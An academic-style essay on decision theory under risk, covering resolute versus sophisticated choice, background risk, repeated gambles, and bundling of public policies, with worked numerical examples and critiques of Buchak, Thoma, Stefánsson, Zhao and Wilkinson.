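Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, links the dispute to two pictures of a person. If a person is a series of momentary selves, sophisticated choice is natural, and nobody is to blame when the selves jointly do badly. If the agent is the person who lasts through time, resolute choice is natural, because it is odd for her to deliberate about today's act while treating tomorrow's as settled. Buchak doesn't decide between these pictures, but suggests that resoluteness may be better for anyone who thinks a person's momentary selves have a unity that separate people lack.

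There is some reason to think they do. The two accomplices want different things, since each cares mainly about his own freedom. The colleague wants more money for himself on both day 1 and day 100, and his attitude to risk doesn't change. He disagrees with his earlier self only because he now knows the results of 99 bets.

This weakens the comparison with strangers, but it doesn't show that he should take the last toss. A difference between other people and one's past self can even count against resoluteness. Buchak reports that the philosopher David Gauthier, who defends a form of resoluteness, thinks other people's concerns always deserve to be taken seriously, while a person's own past concerns can stop mattering once she no longer holds them.

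### When no bet is known to be the last

Stefánsson's argument also assumes that the colleague knows there will be exactly a hundred tosses. Thoma had already pointed out that in ordinary life people usually don't know which bet will be their last, so backward induction has nowhere to start. Thoma says that even a sophisticated chooser will accept each bet if, at each point, several more offers are likely enough.

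This is half right. Suppose each toss has an even chance of being followed by another offer, and the colleague still learns each result before choosing again. If he expects to accept any later offers, today's toss is worth about +$8 to him, so he accepts. If he expects to refuse them, he values today's toss on its own, at −$25, so he refuses. He can hold either expectation and still act on his preferences every time.

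If he doesn't know when the bets will end, we can therefore no longer prove that he must refuse, but it doesn't follow that he will accept. His choice depends on what he expects himself to do, and having accepted before might be enough to settle it. He never has to act against his present preference, so Stefánsson's objection to resoluteness doesn't apply. But Stefánsson's claim that we can predict such a person's choices no longer holds.

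### When the results come late

So far the colleague has learned each result before the next offer. In Thoma's main example, for simplicity, he learns only at the end how much he has won or lost. Thoma says in a footnote that the timing makes no difference to a sophisticated chooser, who "will reject each gamble either way". That claim is wrong for the REU maximiser in Thoma's own example.

On the last day, the colleague refuses the bet if he has no others pending. If he already holds one toss and doesn't know its result, he gains $12.50 by adding a second. If he doesn't know the results of 99 tosses, he gains $46 by adding another, the same as in advance.

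A sophisticated chooser can reason backward from this. He knows that once he has accepted one toss, he will accept every later one. If he has accepted none and only two offers remain, he refuses both, because he prefers no tosses to two. If three or more remain, he accepts the first, because he knows he will take the rest. He therefore accepts all of a hundred tosses without committing himself in advance or ever choosing against his preference.

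Stefánsson's footnote on the same question is sounder. Stefánsson says that if the colleague doesn't learn one result before the next offer, he is choosing between a smaller and a larger bundle, not deciding on an individual bet. This is correct, and it limits the tragedy to cases where results arrive promptly. A person knows within the hour whether lunch was bad, but an investment or a change of career may take years to turn out well or badly, and many other choices come up in the meantime. For choices like these, Thoma's conclusion doesn't depend on resoluteness.

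One formula covers all these cases. Let D be the difference between two independent draws of everything else the colleague has at stake. Adding a toss is then worth

50 − ¼E[max(0, 300 − |D|)] dollars

to him. With nothing else at stake D is always zero, and the formula gives −$25. With one other toss pending, D is zero half the time and $300 in one direction or the other the rest of the time, which gives +$12.50. The more widely his other risks are spread, the closer the value comes to $50.

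### Risks he already carries

The other risks in the formula need not be coin tosses. Thoma remarks that the colleague was probably already taking less favourable gambles every day by holding some of his retirement savings in stocks. If the uncertainty about his savings follows a bell curve, he will accept a single toss once the standard deviation reaches about $90. With a standard deviation of $1,000, the toss is worth about $44 to him.

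Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, prove a more general result that doesn't depend on REU. They assume only that a person respects stochastic dominance, meaning that she doesn't choose an option if another gives her at least as good a chance of ending up with any given sum or more. They then compare a bet's riskiness with the thickness of the lower tail of her background risk, which is how slowly the probability of larger and larger losses falls.

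Their measure of riskiness is one divided by the level of absolute risk aversion at which a person with exponential utility would be indifferent to the bet. For Samuelson's toss that level is about 0.0048, so the riskiness is about $208. Applied to this toss, their theorem implies that she must accept if her background risk is independent of the coin and has a standard deviation of at least $294 under a Laplace distribution, or $377 under a logistic one. Both distributions have thicker tails than the bell curve. (The person with a = 0.005 is not a counterexample. With tails that thick her expected utility is minus infinity whether she takes the toss or not.)

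These are small amounts. Mu and colleagues note that $100,000 invested in a fund that tracks the American stock market has a daily standard deviation of about $1,000. Yet in a survey they cite of a US bank's clients, whose median wealth was over $10 million, 71% turned down a hypothetical even chance of winning $550 or losing $500. They conclude that theories of choice can explain such refusals only by allowing for narrow framing. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) defines this as evaluating a gamble separately from background wealth, and offers a model in which people can combine the two to different degrees.

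Stefánsson's argument about future choices doesn't help the colleague here. His savings are already at risk when Samuelson makes the offer, so he doesn't need to predict or control his later choices. Future risks he can't avoid count in the same way. In the game with a hundred tosses, he can always refuse and keep a certain sum, but a choice between two careers or two medical treatments offers no riskless option. Wilkinson argues that when later options are risky, sophisticated choosers also move towards risk neutrality in their earlier decisions. They become cautious again only near the end of life, when few risks remain.

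An REU maximiser who takes all her risks into account would therefore normally accept the single toss. To defend the colleague's refusal on Buchak's theory, one has to explain why he may ignore his savings when he considers the toss. Limited attention is a fair excuse for using a simplified description, but not once he has noticed that the complete description would change his answer. Narrow framing may well explain why he refused the bet at lunch, but he would still need a reason to frame it narrowly.

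## Rare decisions, high stakes and public policy

Other risks make the colleague's coin toss much more acceptable because a $100 loss is small compared with the ordinary uncertainty in someone's savings. The same may not be true of a choice that has far larger stakes, comes only once, or is made by an official for other people.

### Zhao's case for ignoring risk

Suppose an avalanche has trapped ten hikers. A rescue coordinator can save four for certain or take an even chance of saving all ten. The gamble saves five on average, yet many people would choose the certain four. But if coordinators face the same choice in a hundred avalanches, always gambling saves about 500 people instead of 400, with only a 2.8% chance of saving 400 or fewer.

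In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao builds on this example to argue that nearly everyone should choose the option with the highest expected moral value, even if moderate risk aversion is permissible. The choices in the series need not be alike, but Zhao requires that the risks be independent, that no single decision dominate the rest, and that the person not be "extraordinarily risk-averse".

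Zhao uses either resolute choice or a form of rule consequentialism to get from a preference about the series to a verdict on one choice. On the rule-consequentialist view, each person should follow the rule whose adoption by everyone would give the most preferable prospects. This applies even to a coordinator who might face only one avalanche in her career, because coordinators as a group face many. If she replies that she can't control the others, Zhao answers that she is claiming an exemption from a rule she would want everyone to follow.

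She may not need the rule. Suppose her risk function is r(p) = p², she values every life equally, and she cares about the total number saved anywhere. If everyone else takes the safe option, she values her gamble at 2.5 lives, less than the certain four. If two other coordinators are gambling and she doesn't yet know their results, she values it at about 4.06 lives and prefers to gamble. Coordinators like her all make the wrong choice only if they expect each other to take the safe option.

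Zhao's definition of extraordinary risk aversion comes from Ross's theorem about accepting a long series of good bets. A person is not extraordinarily risk averse if, for every positive a, u(x)e^(ax) approaches zero as x falls without limit. This means that the disutility of losses grows more slowly than exponentially as the losses get larger. Ross's theorem compares a series of bets with doing nothing. Zhao extends it to compare two series by treating the switch from the safe one to the risky one as another series of favourable bets.

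That extension fails because the condition concerns only losses, while the safe series brings gains that grow with its length. Suppose a coordinator's utility is −e^(−0.1x) when x lives are saved and continues as a straight line for losses. She satisfies the condition, but she values one gamble at about 3.8 lives, so she prefers saving four for certain. She also prefers the safe option for any number of avalanches.

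Zhao could add a condition on gains to exclude her, since her choice across a hundred avalanches looks extraordinary. She prefers saving 400 people for certain to a gamble that is almost sure to save between 350 and 650. But her caution about a single avalanche is ordinary, so the argument against her depends on judging her attitude to the whole series unreasonable, much as Kahneman and Rabin judged it unreasonable to refuse the colleague's package.

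### How long is the long run?

Wilkinson replies that risk aversion survives in four kinds of case: when the options have equal expected value, when a person is averse enough to risk, when the stakes are high enough, and, for those who reject resolute choice, when few decisions remain. The first matters least, because expected value theory ranks such options equally and so allows a cautious person always to prefer rescuing one person for certain to an even chance of rescuing two.

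How much aversion is enough depends on the gamble. In Wilkinson's main example, a donor can spend $50 either to cure one person of blindness for certain or to get a 1% chance of curing 101. Wilkinson writes in the accepted manuscript that a donor with r(p) = p² and linear utility switches to the gamble once she faces the choice 11 times. That figure is far too low, because 11 gambles have an REU of about 1.1, against 11 for the safe option. She switches at about 321,000 repetitions, when her donations would total $16 million.

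The estimate for n of the colleague's tosses, 50n − 84.6√n, extends to other gambles with this risk function. Let g be the gamble's advantage in expected value over a certain alternative, and s its standard deviation. The advantage of n repetitions is then about gn − s√(n/π), so the gamble becomes preferable at roughly

n = s²/(πg²).

| Choice | s | g | Repetitions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague's toss, or no bet | $150 | $50 | 3 |
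| Chance of saving ten, or four for certain | 5 lives | 1 life | 8 |
| Chance of curing 101, or one for certain | 10.05 cures | 0.01 cures | about 321,000 |

The correction helps Wilkinson's case. Wilkinson concedes that a moderately risk-averse person who will donate many times cannot justify preferring the safe charity, and so appeals to more extreme attitudes. With the correct figure, a moderate attitude justifies this preference even for someone who makes ten thousand donations.

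But this holds only if the donor considers only the results of her own gifts. If she cares about how many people are cured in total, everything else that affects that number is a background risk. If her uncertainty about the total follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 2,850 cures or more, she prefers the gamble the first time she is offered it. Her actual uncertainty about the world total is almost certainly larger than that. So whether she can justify the safe donation depends less on how many times she gives than on whether she is cautious about the number of people she cures herself or about the total.

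Wilkinson's manuscript also claims too much about expected utility. Its first theorem says that anyone whose absolute risk aversion strictly rises or strictly falls with wealth will eventually side with expected value, given enough repetitions. Consider

u(w) = −e^(−0.005w) − e^(−0.01w).

Absolute risk aversion here falls steadily from nearly 0.01 towards 0.005 as wealth rises. But each of the colleague's bets multiplies the expected size of the first term by about 1.008 and of the second by about 1.43, so every further bet lowers expected utility, and this person refuses any number of them. The proof shows that a bad total becomes improbable, but not that its probability shrinks faster than its disutility grows. Zhao's condition on losses would exclude this function.

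Samuelson assumed only that the person would refuse the bet at every level of wealth in the range. Wilkinson is wrong to say, in a footnote, that he assumed constant absolute risk aversion. A person with the same function as above meets Samuelson's assumption, although her absolute risk aversion is not constant.

### One large decision among many small ones

Wilkinson's examples of high-stakes decisions include Harry Truman's decision to use atomic bombs and Katharine McCormick's decision to fund the research that produced the contraceptive pill. Few people make more than one such decision, and a lifetime of small gambles does little to offset its risk.

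Suppose the colleague, with r(p) = p² and linear utility, is offered one toss that wins $200,000 or loses $100,000. Alone, the toss is worth −$25,000 to him. A hundred of Samuelson's bets are worth about $4,155 to him without the large toss and about −$20,423 with it, so adding the toss still lowers the total value by about $24,577. He would need to hold roughly 354,000 of the small bets to accept the large toss.

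Other large risks make him much more willing to accept the large toss than the small bets do. If his uncertainty about his lifetime earnings follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about $90,000, he will accept the toss without any of the small bets. A decision counts as high-stakes here only if it is large compared with everything else that is uncertain for the person making it.

In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) introduced the idea of adding life's other risks to a gamble and applied it to the original Allais paradox. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 1% chance of nothing, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. REU with r(p) = p² gives both preferences if the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2.

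But someone with a million dollars may still fall ill or lose the money. When Thoma and Weisberg replaced each prize with a bell curve centred on its utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the "certain" million had an REU of about 0.887 and the gamble about 0.900, so the gamble now ranked higher. The second preference did not change, so the theory's results now matched those of expected utility theory. Thoma and Weisberg could restore the usual pattern by assuming a standard deviation of 0.1 and a slightly more cautious risk function, but they argue that nobody can be that sure of how life will go. They accept that other models might do better.

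Wilkinson insists that a theory that departs from expected value only when stakes are high is still a real alternative, because high-stakes decisions are the most important to get right. That seems correct. But if background risk can overturn a preference about a million dollars, fewer decisions may have stakes high enough for the theories to differ than a comparison with small bets suggests.

A later argument would remove even these exceptions for moral choices. It relies on evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act partly by what choosing it indicates about things you can't influence. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, points out that many people, here or far away, probably face choices with similar odds and stakes. If they tend to decide as you do, then when you take a risk, that is evidence that they take similar risks. You are then in effect comparing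 many risky choices with many safe ones, even if you never face the decision again.

This argument depends on controversial premises, including evidential decision theory and the assumption that good and bad effects simply add up, however distant they are. Wilkinson accepts that readers who find risk neutrality implausible may instead take the argument as an objection to evidential decision theory.

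### Judging public policies together

Governments make many risky choices for societies that face many other risks. In *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, Stefánsson argues that officials who take the long-term perspective should therefore accept some policies that look too risky in isolation. The chapter uses "longtermism" to mean only that an official should take this perspective.

Suppose a policy has an even chance of raising total wellbeing by 2 units or lowering it by 1. This is the colleague's toss in different units, so an official with r(p) = p² values it at −0.25. She rejects one or two such policies but accepts three if they are independent. An official who uses expected utility but gives losses in total wellbeing three times the weight of gains would likewise reject one policy and accept three.

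Because policies come up one after another, the official, like the colleague, has to rely on her own later choices. She may also distrust her successors. Stefánsson notes that governments can bind themselves by passing laws that remove the tempting option, as many have done by forbidding politicians to interfere with the central bank's interest rate. The colleague had no such institutions. The chapter gives no rule for how many policies belong in one bundle, and Stefánsson admits to having no good answer.

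A separate argument avoids the problem of commitment, because it uses risks that society will face whatever the official does. Stefánsson supposes that future wellbeing, without the policy, has these chances:

| Total wellbeing | −5 | 0 | 100 | 200 | 205 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 5% |

With r(p) = p², this future is worth 62.025. Adding the policy raises the value to about 62.274 if the policy's success is independent of everything else. The official therefore gains about 0.249 from a policy she would value at −0.25 if the future were certain.

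The example makes the argument look weaker than it is. The gain is modest because the table allows only five possible futures, so two independent draws match about a third of the time. If the futures followed a bell curve with the same spread, the gain would be about 0.49, almost the policy's full expected value of 0.5.

Stefánsson describes the future in the example as "risky but, in expectation, favourable", but only the riskiness matters for this official, because subtracting 1,000 from every total in the table would leave the policy's contribution unchanged. A favourable outlook does matter to the loss-averse official, because it keeps most outcomes above the present level of wellbeing whether the policy succeeds or fails.

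### Policies that fail together

If three of these policies are perfectly correlated, bundling them only multiplies the stakes. They amount to a single gamble between gaining 6 and losing 3, which the official values at −0.75. Stefánsson's example of correlated policies is lifting Covid-19 restrictions in preschools and in high schools, because if one decision turns out badly, the other probably will too. Raising the top rate of tax and legalising recreational drugs are more plausibly independent.

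Correlation also undermines the argument from background risk. Suppose the policy in the table succeeds exactly when the rest of the future turns out well. Its contribution then drops from +0.249 to −0.25, the same as if there were no other risks. So an official should be wary of using the economy's uncertainty to justify a policy that would fail in a recession.

Stefánsson credits Jacob Barrett and Allen Buchanan with a further tension. One reason to experiment with policy is to learn from the results, but the more officials can learn from one experiment about others, the less independent the experiments are. For example, if the failure of drug legalisation would show officials that people respond to incentives differently than they had thought, it might also give them reason to doubt that the tax policy will work.

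An official also cannot treat one lasting policy as a separate gamble for each generation, since a policy that harms one generation will probably harm the next. The long view favours a policy experiment only if people can stop it when it fails and are likely to. In the 1990s Sweden opened state-funded education to private providers. According to Stefánsson, most experts now consider the reform harmful overall, but it created providers that lobby to preserve it, and attempts to cap their dividends have mostly failed. Legalising drugs could create a similar lobby if private companies profit from the sales.

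With the same attitude to risk, looking further ahead can make an official bolder about ordinary reforms but more cautious about extinction. Suppose she expects a series of the +2 or −1 policies and is now offered an even chance of gaining 2 units or causing extinction, which in this simplified example only means that no more policies follow. If she looks ahead to two policies, she would reject both anyway, so extinction would lose her nothing and she accepts the gamble. If she looks ahead to a hundred, they are worth about 41.5 units to her, and she refuses because taking the gamble would cut that to about 11.

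### Whose risks are they?

Stefánsson also imagines a physician who can give a hundred patients a treatment with an even chance of adding 2 units to a patient's wellbeing or taking away 1. Treating all of them would almost certainly raise total wellbeing. But each patient still faces a single gamble, and a patient with r(p) = p² and no other risks would refuse it.

Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, explains why these perspectives can conflict. One can add up everyone's welfare in each outcome and then apply a risk function to the totals, as Stefánsson's official does, or assess each person's prospects using that person's own attitude to risk and then combine the results. Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes to risk supports the second method. On that method, treating a hundred patients instead of one gives the physician no new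 reason to go ahead. A series of policies that affect the same people is different, because each person then has many chances to recover a loss.

Buchak proposes that we should be very risk-avoidant when our choices mainly affect future people, whose attitudes we don't know. Richard Pettigrew had argued that such caution would push total utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of welfare, towards favouring early human extinction. Mogensen objects to Buchak's proposal that assessing a decision person by person doesn't work when the decision affects who will exist, because someone who exists in only some of the outcomes has no risk-weighted expected welfare to count. If that is right, respect for individual attitudes can restrict bundling among people alive now but gives little guidance about the distant future.

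The designers of autonomous machines face a related choice. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, argues that a self-driving car acting for its owner may reasonably be as cautious as people ordinarily are, but that a manufacturer or regulator deciding for many cars at once should make each one risk neutral, because that almost certainly gives better results overall. A passenger could still object, as a patient could, that the good results may go to other people.
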